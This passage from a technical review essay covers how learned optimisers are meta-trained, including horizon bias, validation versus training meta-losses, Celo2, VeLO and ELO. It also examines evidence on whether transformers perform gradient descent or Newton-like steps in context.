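To do so, outer training needs the gradient of $J$, which tends to vanish or explode. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach*, proved that this happens even if the rule is ordinary gradient descent and $\phi$ is only its learning rate. For example, take the loss ½(10a² + 0.1b²) and start from a = b = 1. At learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies a by 1 − 10η and b by 1 − 0.1η. The sign of a alternates at rates of both 0.19 and 0.21, but its size shrinks by a tenth per step at 0.19 and grows by a tenth per step at 0.21. After 100 steps, the derivative of the final loss with respect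 to the rate is about −0.02 at 0.19 and about 1.7 trillion at 0.21. Outer training that follows such gradients will either barely change the learning rate or change it far too much.

Wang and colleagues show that using the logarithm of the final loss as the score keeps the gradient within reasonable bounds. But standard software can still fail, because it computes this gradient as a ratio of two numbers that may both be extremely large or extremely small.

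Many researchers now avoid differentiating through the run. Evolution strategies, an older method, add small random changes $\delta_k$ to $\phi$, run the optimiser with each, and weight the changes by the resulting losses:

$$\text{estimated gradient} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\;\underset{k}{\text{average}}\,\big[\,\delta_k \, J(\phi+\delta_k)\,\big]$$

Here the average runs over all the changes tried, and $\sigma$ is their typical size. The estimate takes a lot of compute if every trial has to finish a whole training run. A variant called persistent evolution strategies updates $\phi$ after short segments (50 steps in Celo2) and lets the target network continue from where it was. It also keeps a running total of the random changes, so that a loss late in the run still counts for or against changes made early on. Without this total, the estimate would ignore each update's later effects and be biased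 towards short-term results.

### Mechanisms inside trained rules

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks as optimisers on four small problems: random linear regressions, a curved two-dimensional valley called the Rosenbrock function, a toy classification problem, and a handwritten-digit classifier with 82,250 weights. The optimisers received only the gradient as input, and the meta-loss was the average training loss. On each problem, the learned rule achieved a lower average training loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, although the researchers had tuned each of these standard optimisers by trying 2,500 settings.

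To see how a learned optimiser worked, they froze its memory at one moment and plotted the update it would make for a range of gradients. Ordinary gradient descent gives a straight line through zero, with the learning rate as its slope. Momentum, which keeps a weight moving in the direction of earlier updates, shifts the line up or down. Clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the ends of the line, and an adaptive learning rate changes its slope.

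The learned rules turned out to use momentum. Their memory settled at a fixed point as the gradients faded, and near this point the rule behaved almost linearly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could then rewrite it as a sum of separate components, each following

$$v_j \leftarrow \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}$$

This is momentum with several time scales $\beta_j$, each with its own learning rate $\alpha_j$. In the rule for the Rosenbrock function, one component accounted for nearly all of the rule's effect. Some rules had learned exactly the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and they performed the same as tuned momentum.

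They also clipped large gradients, which helps on problems like the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)². Its slope in the x direction is −2 at (0, 0) but −4,006 at (−2, −1), a corner of the region where the training runs started. A learning rate small enough to be safe at that corner would hardly move the weights at (0, 0). The learned rule's update levelled off as gradients grew. Across the four problems, clipping was stronger where gradients large enough to trigger it were more common, so the clipping reflects the task distribution. The researchers also found learning-rate schedules and several ways of adapting the rate, some of them new.

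People had already invented most of these techniques, which suggests that outer training and human designers were solving much the same problem. The influence of the particular criterion is visible in the loss curves for linear regression. The learned rule made its gains early, whereas tuned momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run. The learned rule had the better average loss over the whole run, because early losses are the largest and dominate that average.

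### The horizon of the meta-loss

The quadratic loss ½(10a² + 0.1b²) shows how strongly the choice of criterion can matter. Suppose that outer training only has to choose between learning rates of 0.1 and 0.19, again starting from a = b = 1, where the loss is 5.05. The figures in this constructed example are:

| Criterion | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.19 | Better rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 1 step | 0.049 | 4.10 | 0.1 |
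| Average loss over steps 1 to 100 | 0.021 | 0.226 | 0.1 |
| Loss after 100 steps | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 0.19 |

At a rate of 0.1, the first step reduces a to zero, which removes almost all of the loss, but b then shrinks by only 1% per step. At 0.19, a overshoots to −0.9 and takes dozens of steps to die away, but b shrinks by 1.9% per step, which gives a lower loss in the long run. If outer training could set any fixed rate, it would arrive at about 0.100 when minimising the loss after one step and about 0.194 when minimising the final loss after 100. The middle row shows that a long run does not by itself favour the higher rate, because when every step counts equally, the large losses at the start outweigh the lower loss at the end.

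This conflict depends on using a single fixed rate. A schedule that used 0.1 for the first step and 10 for the second would reach the minimum exactly. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that, for any noiseless quadratic loss, choosing the rate and momentum that give the lowest loss at the next step is already the best long-term policy. They found that a conflict appears when the gradients are noisy and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, as in most neural-network training.

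Noise keeps the weights jittering along the steep directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter and immediately lowers the loss, so a criterion based on the loss one step ahead favours it. The rate then becomes too small for progress along the shallow directions. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a noisy quadratic loss with 1,000 dimensions. After 250 steps, the loss was 4.25 with the schedule optimised for the final loss, 42.19 with the best fixed setting, and 63.86 with the schedule optimised one step ahead. The schedule optimised for the final loss kept its rate high for about 50 steps, during which the steep directions hardly improved, before lowering it.

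They found the same effect on a small classifier of handwritten digits, whose learning rate followed

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}}$$

Outer training tuned the initial learning rate $\alpha_0$ and the exponent $\beta$, which sets how fast the rate decays. The exponent tuned for runs of 100 steps was more than a hundred times the one tuned for runs of 20,000. When both schedules were run for 20,000 steps, the one tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss over a thousand times higher. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained.

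Wu and colleagues gave outer training plenty of time, so the poor schedules were very nearly the best ones by the short-horizon criterion. Outer training that optimises this criterion poorly may get stuck on settings that happen to work well over long runs, and improving it would then produce a worse optimiser.

The experiments tuned a couple of numbers in a hand-written optimiser, but Wu and colleagues expect the same problem in fully learned rules, because an update rule can contain a schedule without an explicit learning rate. Some learned optimisers have behaved as they expect. The optimiser in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) kept up with the best tuned methods early in training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but its loss rose again later. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a learned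 optimiser to train new learned optimisers from scratch. It did about as well as Adam for 10,000 steps, the length of the runs in its own outer training, and then the results got worse.

These failures may instead occur because the rule was never trained on the late part of a long run, so it makes errors there that accumulate. That would show a lack of competence outside the training range rather than a preference for early gains. The schedules of Wu and colleagues are better evidence of a preference, because the short-horizon criterion selected a faster decay.

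### Training loss or validation loss

Defining the meta-loss also requires choosing which data to evaluate it on. The optimiser takes its gradients from a task's training data, but outer training can score the result on either those data or validation data, which are fresh examples from the same task.

A small constructed case shows the difference. Each task is an unknown number, drawn with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are $n$ measurements of it with noise of variance 4. The optimiser starts from a guess of 0 and takes one gradient step on the average of half the squared errors. At rate $\eta$ this step lands on $\eta$ times the mean of the measurements. If the score uses the same measurements, the best rate is always 1, which fits them as closely as a single number can. If it uses new measurements of the same quantity, the best rate is

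$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + 4/n}$$

The rate is 0.2 for a single measurement and 0.96 for a hundred. Training on the validation score has set how much the rule discounts its data, and the rate equals the shrinkage that a Bayesian learner with the right prior would apply. With plenty of data, the two criteria nearly agree.

Wang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for gradient descent on least-squares problems. When there are only half as many examples as unknowns, for instance, and the noise is large, a learning rate chosen by training loss performs much worse on fresh data than one chosen by validation loss. With many examples, the learning rate chosen by training loss comes close to the best achievable error. Their experiments showed the same pattern when the update rule was a neural network. But Bai and colleagues proved that training loss can do better than validation loss when outer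 training learns a common starting point for many tasks and the data contain no noise.

Metz and colleagues trained their learned optimiser on about 6,000 tasks, with validation loss as the criterion, and then tested it on the function ½(x − y)². All points with x = y minimise this function equally well. From the point (3, 1), ordinary gradient descent would end at (2, 2), the nearest solution, and Adam's runs also ended at the nearest point on the diagonal. The learned optimiser moved towards the diagonal but also drifted along it to (0, 0), as if the function contained a penalty on large weights.

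Such penalties are a common way of making networks generalise better, so outer training on a validation score would have favoured a rule that behaved as though one were present. The rule continued to behave this way on a function with no data and nothing to generalise to. This may be the clearest example of an inherited bias in the literature, though it does not quite prove where the bias came from. A stronger case would need the same test on an otherwise identical rule whose outer training used the training loss.

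The design of the rule also mattered. The optimiser of Metz and colleagues receives the current value of each weight, whereas the rules that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied receive only gradients. On this function the gradients are the same at (3, 1) as at (13, 11), so a rule that receives only gradients would make identical updates from both points. It could not have been trained to find the origin from both, whatever the criterion.

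Some researchers deliberately write a preference into the criterion. *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize* (2023) adds a term that favours flatness to the meta-objective. A solution is flat if the loss changes little when the weights move slightly, and many researchers associate flat solutions with better performance on new data. The resulting optimisers led the networks they trained to flatter solutions, and those networks generalised better.

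### How far the rules transfer

An optimiser is of little use if it works only on its training tasks, as the first ones did. *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023) found that its learned optimisers coped well with new network architectures on the same data set, but had difficulty with the same architecture on a new data set. Its optimisers, scored on validation loss, needed about 200 iterations to reach a test loss that the comparison methods reached only after 600.

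The most ambitious response was to enlarge the task distribution. Metz and colleagues had found in 2020 that more training tasks led to much better results on new ones, and in 2022 they presented VeLO, whose outer training covered thousands of tasks. This training used 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. VeLO chooses its own step sizes, and a user only has to state how many steps the run will last. It outperformed Adam on a wide variety of tasks. Moudgil and colleagues, who were presenting a rival optimiser, report that VeLO failed on networks with more than 600 million weights, though they also call it the most powerful learned optimiser up to that point.

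VeLO was trained to minimise the loss at the end of a run, and Moudgil and colleagues think its behaviour reflects this. When it trained an image classifier on ImageNet, the overall size of the weights changed in an unusual way, which they attribute to the rule working towards a low final loss.

Their own optimiser, Celo2, needed only 4.5 hours of outer training on a single graphics processor. Its four training tasks were to train tiny classifiers on images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and the criterion was the average loss. They then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks in its outer training. Celo2 remained stable and beat a tuned AdamW, the variant of Adam that is standard for language models. On ImageNet it ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of its longest training run, and matched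 VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

Celo2 achieved this partly by learning only the direction of each update, not its length. It rescales the small network's output for each weight matrix to a standard size, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam. A short horizon distorted the learning rate and schedule in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, so Celo2 avoids much of that problem by not learning them. On a language model with 30 million weights, the rescaling lowered the validation loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Varying the training tasks, by multiplying each task's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, helped even more, lowering the loss from 4.417 to 3.812.

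Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-written optimiser. Muon averages past gradients and then orthogonalises the result, which evens out the size of the update across directions. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in orthogonalising the output of the learned network instead of the averaged gradient. On a language model with 124 million weights, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were effectively tied, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. We would expect this pattern from an optimiser selected for its average loss, although a single comparison can't establish the cause.

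Later in 2026, Huang, Thérien and colleagues addressed the horizon directly in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. In ordinary outer training, every run begins with random weights, so the rule is trained far more on early steps than on late ones. Their method, ELO, saves the target network's state at the point of lowest loss in each run, just before progress stalls or reverses. Four times out of five, the next run resumes from a saved state.

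On its own this made outer training unstable, because a rule that still makes large errors got pushed into the situations where errors do most damage. Huang and colleagues therefore had the rule imitate a hand-written expert at first:

$$L_{\text{meta}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{task}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over outer training. The imitation loss compares the direction and size of the two optimisers' updates, with more emphasis on direction.

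ELO helped a simple learned optimiser without Celo2's refinements the most. When this optimiser trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy was 32.1% after conventional outer training and 75.2% after ELO. The optimiser's architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the way it was outer-trained. In the ablation experiments, imitation accounted for much of the improvement, and resuming from saved states added an advantage that grew later in the run. ELO raised Celo2's accuracy from 75.9% to 76.4%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW.

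ELO's version of Celo2 also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones. For lack of computing power, they did the outer training on the same four tiny image tasks that Moudgil and colleagues used, and they expect larger-scale outer training to help. The method also adds some overhead.

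One of their side results bears on the choice between training and validation loss. Data augmentation makes random changes to the images so that they are harder to memorise. The learned optimisers tended to overfit with the amount of augmentation that suited AdamW, and did best with more, which made AdamW perform worse. Optimisers scored on how quickly they reduce the training loss might well behave like this, but the experiment did not vary the criterion, so the link remains a conjecture.

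### Rules that learn the inner loss

A learned optimiser receives its loss from outside. In reinforcement learning, outer training can learn the loss as well. An agent there should earn as much reward as possible, but the reward comes from an environment that it usually cannot differentiate. Hand-written methods therefore reduce a substitute loss. One of the simplest is

$$L = -R \,\log \pi_\theta(\text{action})$$

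where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and $R$ is the reward that followed. Reducing this loss makes well-rewarded actions more probable. A learned rule puts a neural network $L_\phi$ in place of the formula:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta, \text{experience})$$

Outer training then adjusts $\phi$ so that agents which learn by reducing $L_\phi$ end up earning more reward.

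The learned loss need not resemble the reward. In a constructed example, an agent can pull one of two levers. Lever A always pays 1. Lever B pays 3 in a quarter of all environments and nothing in the rest, so it pays 0.75 on average. If each agent lives for one pull, the best loss makes A more probable. If it lives for ten pulls, an agent that always pulls A earns 10, while one that tries B first and then keeps to the better lever earns 14.25 on average. Outer training with long lives would therefore favour a loss that at first makes B more probable, even though B pays less on average. Someone who examined this loss without knowing how long the agents had lived might conclude that it had the wrong aim.

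Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, describes two systems of this type. One is his own MetaGenRL, which learned a loss that trained agents well on a range of simulated robot-control tasks. The other is learned policy gradient, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2020. They published a newer discovered rule in *Nature* in 2025. Kirsch reports that this line of work has produced rules that carry over from toy environments to simulated robots and Atari games.

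In both systems a person still wrote much of the inner procedure, including the gradient step. Kirsch places learned learners on a scale by how much of this human-written structure they keep. Methods with a learned loss are near the high end, and agents that adapt through memory with frozen weights are near the low end. Methods with more structure can reuse what people already know about learning algorithms, while those with less have to learn more of how to learn from the task distribution. Celo2 added structure by letting the user set the learning rate again, and it transferred much further than its training tasks would have suggested.

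### Whether the biases amount to aims

One can accept all of these results and still deny that a learned optimiser has aims, since hand-written optimisers also have biases. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020) notes that different optimisers, including stochastic gradient descent, have different implicit biases, which determine the solutions they find. When gradient descent minimises ½(x − y)², it finds the solution nearest its starting point, but nobody infers from this that it aims to stay nearby. A learned optimiser's bias comes from outer training, but it can likewise be a regular effect of how the rule computes its updates. This view fits Hubinger and colleagues' decision to exclude learned optimisers from their definition of mesa-optimisers.

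The way the biases fail supports this reply. A system that pursued low loss as an aim should change its methods when they stop working. The schedule that Wu and colleagues obtained for 100 steps keeps shrinking the learning rate over 20,000 steps, even though this leaves the loss a thousand times higher than it could have been. VeLO is a less clear case because it receives the intended length of the run and the current training loss, so it can adjust its behaviour as the end of the run approaches. A rule that had only learned which update sizes suit each fraction of a run could do the same, so this flexibility is weak evidence of an aim.

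The biases could still be harmful despite this reply. Large networks usually have many solutions that fit their training data about equally well, and the optimiser helps determine which one a user gets. Metz and colleagues warned that a learned optimiser's biases may not suit the user's goals, and that researchers had no good way to identify them. They also mentioned the safety concern of Hubinger and colleagues but saw no immediate danger in their own work.

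The reply is less complete for learned reinforcement-learning rules. $L_\phi$ is a real loss that no person wrote, and the inner procedure reduces it by gradient descent, so these systems do have an inner objective in the computational sense. But it is a loss on the agent's weights given its experience, and it belongs to the training procedure. An agent trained with it could still acquire goals of its own, as it could under a loss written by a person.

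## Do trained transformers compute gradient steps?

Learned reinforcement-learning rules are built around an explicit loss, but the forward pass of an ordinary transformer has no built-in loss, so researchers have to infer from its answers and activations whether it takes gradient steps. Answers alone are a poor guide, because different algorithms can give the same answer. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, a gradient step at rate 0.1 gave 3.0, and so did a learner that could only choose between slopes of +1 and −1. When the answers in the pairs were doubled to 4 and 8, the gradient step gave 6.0, while the other learner still gave 3.0.

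### What counts as evidence for an algorithm

One extra prompt rarely establishes that a transformer computes a gradient step, because another method may make the same prediction. Ridge regression with a penalty of 5 finds a weight of 10/(5 + 5) = 1 on the original pairs and 2 when the answers are doubled, so it also predicts 3.0 and 6.0. With these inputs, both methods multiply the answers by the same factors, so changing the answers cannot separate them, but changing the inputs can. On (3, 6) and (6, 12), the gradient step predicts 27 and ridge regression predicts 5.4. No experiment on answers can distinguish a single gradient step from kernel smoothing, because the two descriptions are equivalent.

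The table lists the usual kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | How a different algorithm can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loss | The two learners are about equally good | Guesses of 5 and 7 are equally far from 6 |
| Equal predictions | They make the same errors on the prompts tested | They may differ on other prompts, as ridge regression does |
| Equal sensitivity | Their predictions shift alike when an input shifts | The experimenter may have varied an uninformative input |
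| Decodable quantities | The activations contain a number that the algorithm would compute on the way | Later layers may ignore that number |
| Interventions | Changing the number changes the output as the algorithm predicts | The change may disturb something else as well |

The result of a sensitivity comparison can depend on which input the researchers vary. When von Oswald and colleagues compared their trained layer with a gradient step, they varied the query. In the example above, varying the query would not distinguish the gradient step from the learner with two tasks, because both predict with a weight of 1. Changing the first stored answer would distinguish them, because raising it from 2 to 3 raises the gradient step's prediction by 0.3 and leaves the other learner's unchanged.

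### The claim about GPT

Dai and colleagues made the boldest claim in this debate, that GPT models trained only on text in effect finetune themselves on the examples in a prompt. Their argument starts with a linear layer that gradient descent has already trained. Each training input $x_i$ has left behind an error signal $e_i$, which is the gradient at the layer's output times the negative learning rate. The layer then computes

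$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0\,x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x), \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i e_i\,x_i^\top$$

The sum is linear attention again, with the errors as values and the old inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues then apply the same algebra in reverse. They remove the softmax from an attention head and split its output into a part that comes from the question's own tokens and a part that comes from the examples:

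$$W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

Here $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is what the head would apply with no examples in the prompt (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). They call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients" and treat $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ as the result of gradient descent.

The first equation describes gradient descent because its $e_i$ comes from comparing a prediction with a target. The reversal loses that comparison, since $v_i$ in the second equation is only the value matrix applied to a token. Values of 5 and −7 with keys of 1 and 2 add up to a "weight change" of 5×1 − 7×2 = −9 without any comparison between a prediction and a target. The algebra holds for any weights, including random ones, so the case for the claim depends on the experiments.

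Dai and colleagues tested two existing GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification data sets, mostly of opinions and reviews. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they finetuned it on the same examples, in the same order, in a single pass that changed only the key and value matrices. They then measured how closely the two procedures agreed.

Among the questions that finetuning corrected, the prompt with examples also corrected 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. But a method that answers nearly every question correctly will also get right most of the questions that any other method does. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the larger model answered 95.0% correctly with examples in the prompt, so the 96.8% overlap there is little evidence about mechanism. On SST-5, which has five grades of opinion, the overlap was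 71.6% and the accuracy only 46.5%, which is better evidence that the two methods tend to get the same questions right.

The accuracies suggest that examples in the prompt do not cause the same weight changes as finetuning. On SST-2, the larger model scored 71.4% with no examples, 76.9% after finetuning and 95.0% with examples in the prompt. If the weight changes were the same, the last two scores should have been about equal.

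Dai and colleagues compared the change that the examples made to each attention layer's output with the change that finetuning made. They measured the cosine between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages for the two models were modest, at 0.19 and 0.23, compared with almost exactly 0 for random changes. Two measures of where the model directed its attention also showed modest agreement.

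Random changes are also too weak a baseline. A random change usually makes a model worse, while finetuning and in-context examples both make it better at the same task. Any two changes that push a model towards answering "positive" or "negative" probably have something in common, whatever produced them.

Dai and colleagues also built a new attention layer by analogy with momentum, adding a moving average of past values to the output. This raised average accuracy on six data sets from 51.9% to 54.7%. They present the result as further support, but they explain that the moving average gives recent tokens more influence, which other researchers had already found helpful in language models. That would explain the improvement without any gradient descent. They acknowledge that standard softmax attention may work in a more complex way than their derivation assumes.

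### Untrained networks as a control

A network with random weights cannot learn from examples in its prompt. If it scores as well as a trained network on a measure of similarity to finetuning, the measure reflects something other than learning. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) ran this control in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using the 1.3-billion-weight model and five of the six data sets. They also corrected a flaw in the cosine measure.

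Dai and colleagues rescaled each layer's output to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose two unrelated random vectors are added separately to an output $z$, each making the total twice as long as $z$. The cosine between the two changes should be 0. After rescaling, however, both changes contain a piece of $-z$, which raises their cosine to 0.25, higher than either average in the original study. Without the rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-weight model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

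On the corrected measure, the random network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of the five data sets. On SST-2, it scored 0.09 and the trained network scored 0.05. This removes most of the claim's support from the layer outputs. The evidence from the attention patterns is less clear. On that comparison, the trained network scored well above the random one on SST-5 (0.31 against 0.05) and somewhat above it on two other sets, and the two networks differed little on the remaining two.

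Deutch and colleagues add a structural objection. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's computation can depend only on the layers before it. During finetuning, a layer's gradient also depends on the layers after it, because the error is passed back from the output. A forward pass has no obvious way to obtain that information before the layer runs. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of gradient descent that respects the order of the layers. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next word, computes the loss on that prediction, and updates only that layer.

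The variant resembled in-context learning more closely. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for layer outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention. These values are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out mundane explanations, such as the variant's much larger gradients.

They also point out that the two main claims in the field concern different gradients. Dai and colleagues mean the gradient of a language model's loss with respect to its own weights, a very complicated function of billions of numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues mean the gradient of a squared error with respect to a small linear model that exists only in the activations, so evidence against the first claim does not count against the second. In a comment under the Alignment Forum discussion *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited his claim to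 transformers built from self-attention alone and to the simple problems in his paper. He said he was looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models.

### Order, sparsity and a direct comparison

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) criticise the inference from small models to large ones. Showing that some weights make a transformer run gradient descent does not show that training on ordinary text leads to such weights.

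One of their arguments is that the key and query matrices in real models have too few zeros to match the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. I don't think this argument is strong, because the zeros come from a convenient choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates in which the network represents its tokens would fill the matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what a linear attention layer computes.

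A better argument is that the order of the examples affects in-context learning. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before each update, so their order cannot matter. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and the output probabilities varied considerably. They would not have varied if in-context learning were full-batch gradient descent.

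Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter when gradient descent is applied to one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Suppose the examples are the inconsistent pairs (1, 2) and (1, 4), the rate is 0.5 and the starting weight is 0. In this order, the weight moves to 1 and then to 2.5, while in the opposite order it moves to 2 and stays there. But Shen and colleagues did test sequential methods, and found that in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order.

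That result is evidence against the claim that a prompt finetunes the model, but weaker evidence against the claim that the model computes gradient steps in its activations. When each token can attend only to earlier ones, successive steps correct the early examples using models fitted to less data, so even a network that computed these steps perfectly would be sensitive to the order of its examples.

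Shen and colleagues also directly compared in-context learning with finetuning on LLaMA-7B, using four classification data sets and one to eight examples. They finetuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, because work on small models suggested that this matrix might contain a hidden linear model. They measured accuracy and how much the ten most probable next words overlapped. In-context learning and finetuning consistently overlapped less than two runs of in-context learning with the examples in different orders. Finetuning also used data much less efficiently than in-context learning. On news topics, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

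These comparisons also have weaknesses. Finetuning ran for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which risks overfitting, whereas any gradient descent inside a forward pass would have to fit into a few dozen layers. Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of finetuned models that differed in learning rate or stage of training. Low overlap between finetuning and in-context learning is therefore weaker evidence against the equivalence than it first appears. Shen and colleagues concede that they could not search every part of the network for a hidden model, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

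Together, these studies leave the claim about GPT with little support, but none of them tested whether a language model fits some small model in its activations.

### A prompt as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) returned to the idea of implicit finetuning in a more general form. It proved that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a small change to the block's weights. The theorem does not require linear attention or any assumption about the task.

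The simplest case has one number in each place. Suppose that the attention layer passes on a signal of 1 when it sees the question alone and 3 when it also sees the examples, and that the feedforward network after it begins by multiplying the signal by a weight of 2. With the examples, the result is 2 × 3 = 6. Without them, raising the weight to 6 gives the same result, 6 × 1 = 6. In general, with $A(x)$ for the signal from the question alone, $A(C, x)$ for the signal with the context $C$, and $W$ for the first weight matrix of the feedforward network, the change is

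$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$$

This matrix has rank one, so it changes the network's response along a single direction of input and leaves the response to every perpendicular direction unchanged. It is also the smallest change that works. Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equivalence numerically in a ten-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to further positions in the text and further blocks, where the change still has rank one. The paper leaves application to models trained on language for future work.

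If tokens arrive one at a time, the equivalent weights move in steps, and Dherin and colleagues show that one can write those steps as gradient descent. But they also explain, in a remark on their own proposition, why this is no great discovery. Any sequence of steps $G_i$ whatever satisfies

$$W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i = W_i - h\,\nabla_W L_i(W_i) \quad\text{with}\quad L_i(W) = -\tfrac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

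Suppose a weight goes from 1 to 5 and then to −2. With a learning rate of 1, the first step is gradient descent on the loss −4W and the second is gradient descent on the loss 7W. Both losses fit their steps, but they are useless because they are derived from the steps themselves, change every time, have no minimum, and cannot be used to predict the third step. The claim that a network reduces a loss is informative only if we can state the loss before seeing the steps and the same loss accounts for all of them.

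The weight change also differs from ordinary learning because it depends on the question. Ordinary training uses the examples to set the weights before any question is asked, and the same weights then serve every question. In the theorem, each new question needs a new $\Delta W$. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single change that would work for all questions by fitting one to a sample of them. On a one-layer network for linear regression, the fitted change became more accurate on new questions as the sample grew to 100. A single change of this kind is closer to what people mean by learning, but it is an approximation and does not follow from the exact theorem.

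Their best evidence for real learning comes from an experiment that fixes the loss in advance. They took a transformer trained on linear regression and finetuned its feedforward weights on the same examples that they put in the prompt. The error on new questions fell in much the same way with finetuning as with prompting, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This result goes beyond the algebra, but the network's outer training consisted of regression, and the untrained control of Deutch and colleagues would be as useful here as it was for GPT.

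Dherin and colleagues also observe that the successive weight changes shrink smoothly towards zero when attention supplies the signal, but remain erratic when a recurrent network does. They suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at learning in context. The shrinking is not evidence for gradient descent in particular, because a Bayesian learner's predictions also stabilise as evidence accumulates, and the equivalent weights of a network that imitated one would do the same.

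### Faster algorithms than gradient descent

Small models allow much stricter tests, which compare gradient descent with other precisely defined algorithms. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with softmax attention on noiseless regression problems with 20 unknowns and up to 40 examples. They compared its layers with gradient descent and with an iterative version of Newton's method, which is called a second-order method because it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

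For least squares, Newton's method comes down to finding the inverse of $S$, the matrix of products of the inputs. It improves an estimate $M$ by the rule

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

and then multiplies by the products of inputs and answers. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5 and those products sum to 10. Starting from $M = 0.1$, the rule gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, approaching 0.2. The predictions for the query 3 are 3.0, 4.5, 5.625 and 5.977.

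Gradient descent at rate 0.1 reaches the same four predictions after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. We therefore can't distinguish the methods by a single matching prediction, at least in this one-dimensional case, but they differ in how quickly they move through the predictions. Fu and colleagues measured this pace in the trained transformer by freezing the network, fitting a new linear output to each layer, and finding how many iterations of each method best matched that layer's predictions.

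The transformer converged at a rate similar to Newton's method. From about the third layer to the ninth, each additional layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and by the last few layers the network had essentially reached the exact least-squares answer. The equivalent number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers matched hundreds of steps, so the network could not have been taking one plain gradient step per layer.

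A second experiment made the problems harder for gradient descent. The inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest, and the directions changed with every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer still solved the problems in 12 layers and matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier ones. Ahn and colleagues had proved that the best single-layer network stores a fixed rate for each direction in its weights. That explanation fails here because the directions changed between prompts. No fixed set of rates would suit every prompt, so the network had to compute the correction from the examples.

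Fu and colleagues observed this behaviour in trained transformers but did not prove it optimal. They also proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations exactly, but the proof uses attention that, unlike the trained network's, has no softmax and is not restricted to earlier tokens. The trained network seems to use the stored answers earlier than this construction does. The construction leaves them out until the iterations are over, and five more layers then produce the prediction. In the trained network, a simple linear output could already produce good predictions from the middle layers, so the answers must have entered the computation by then.

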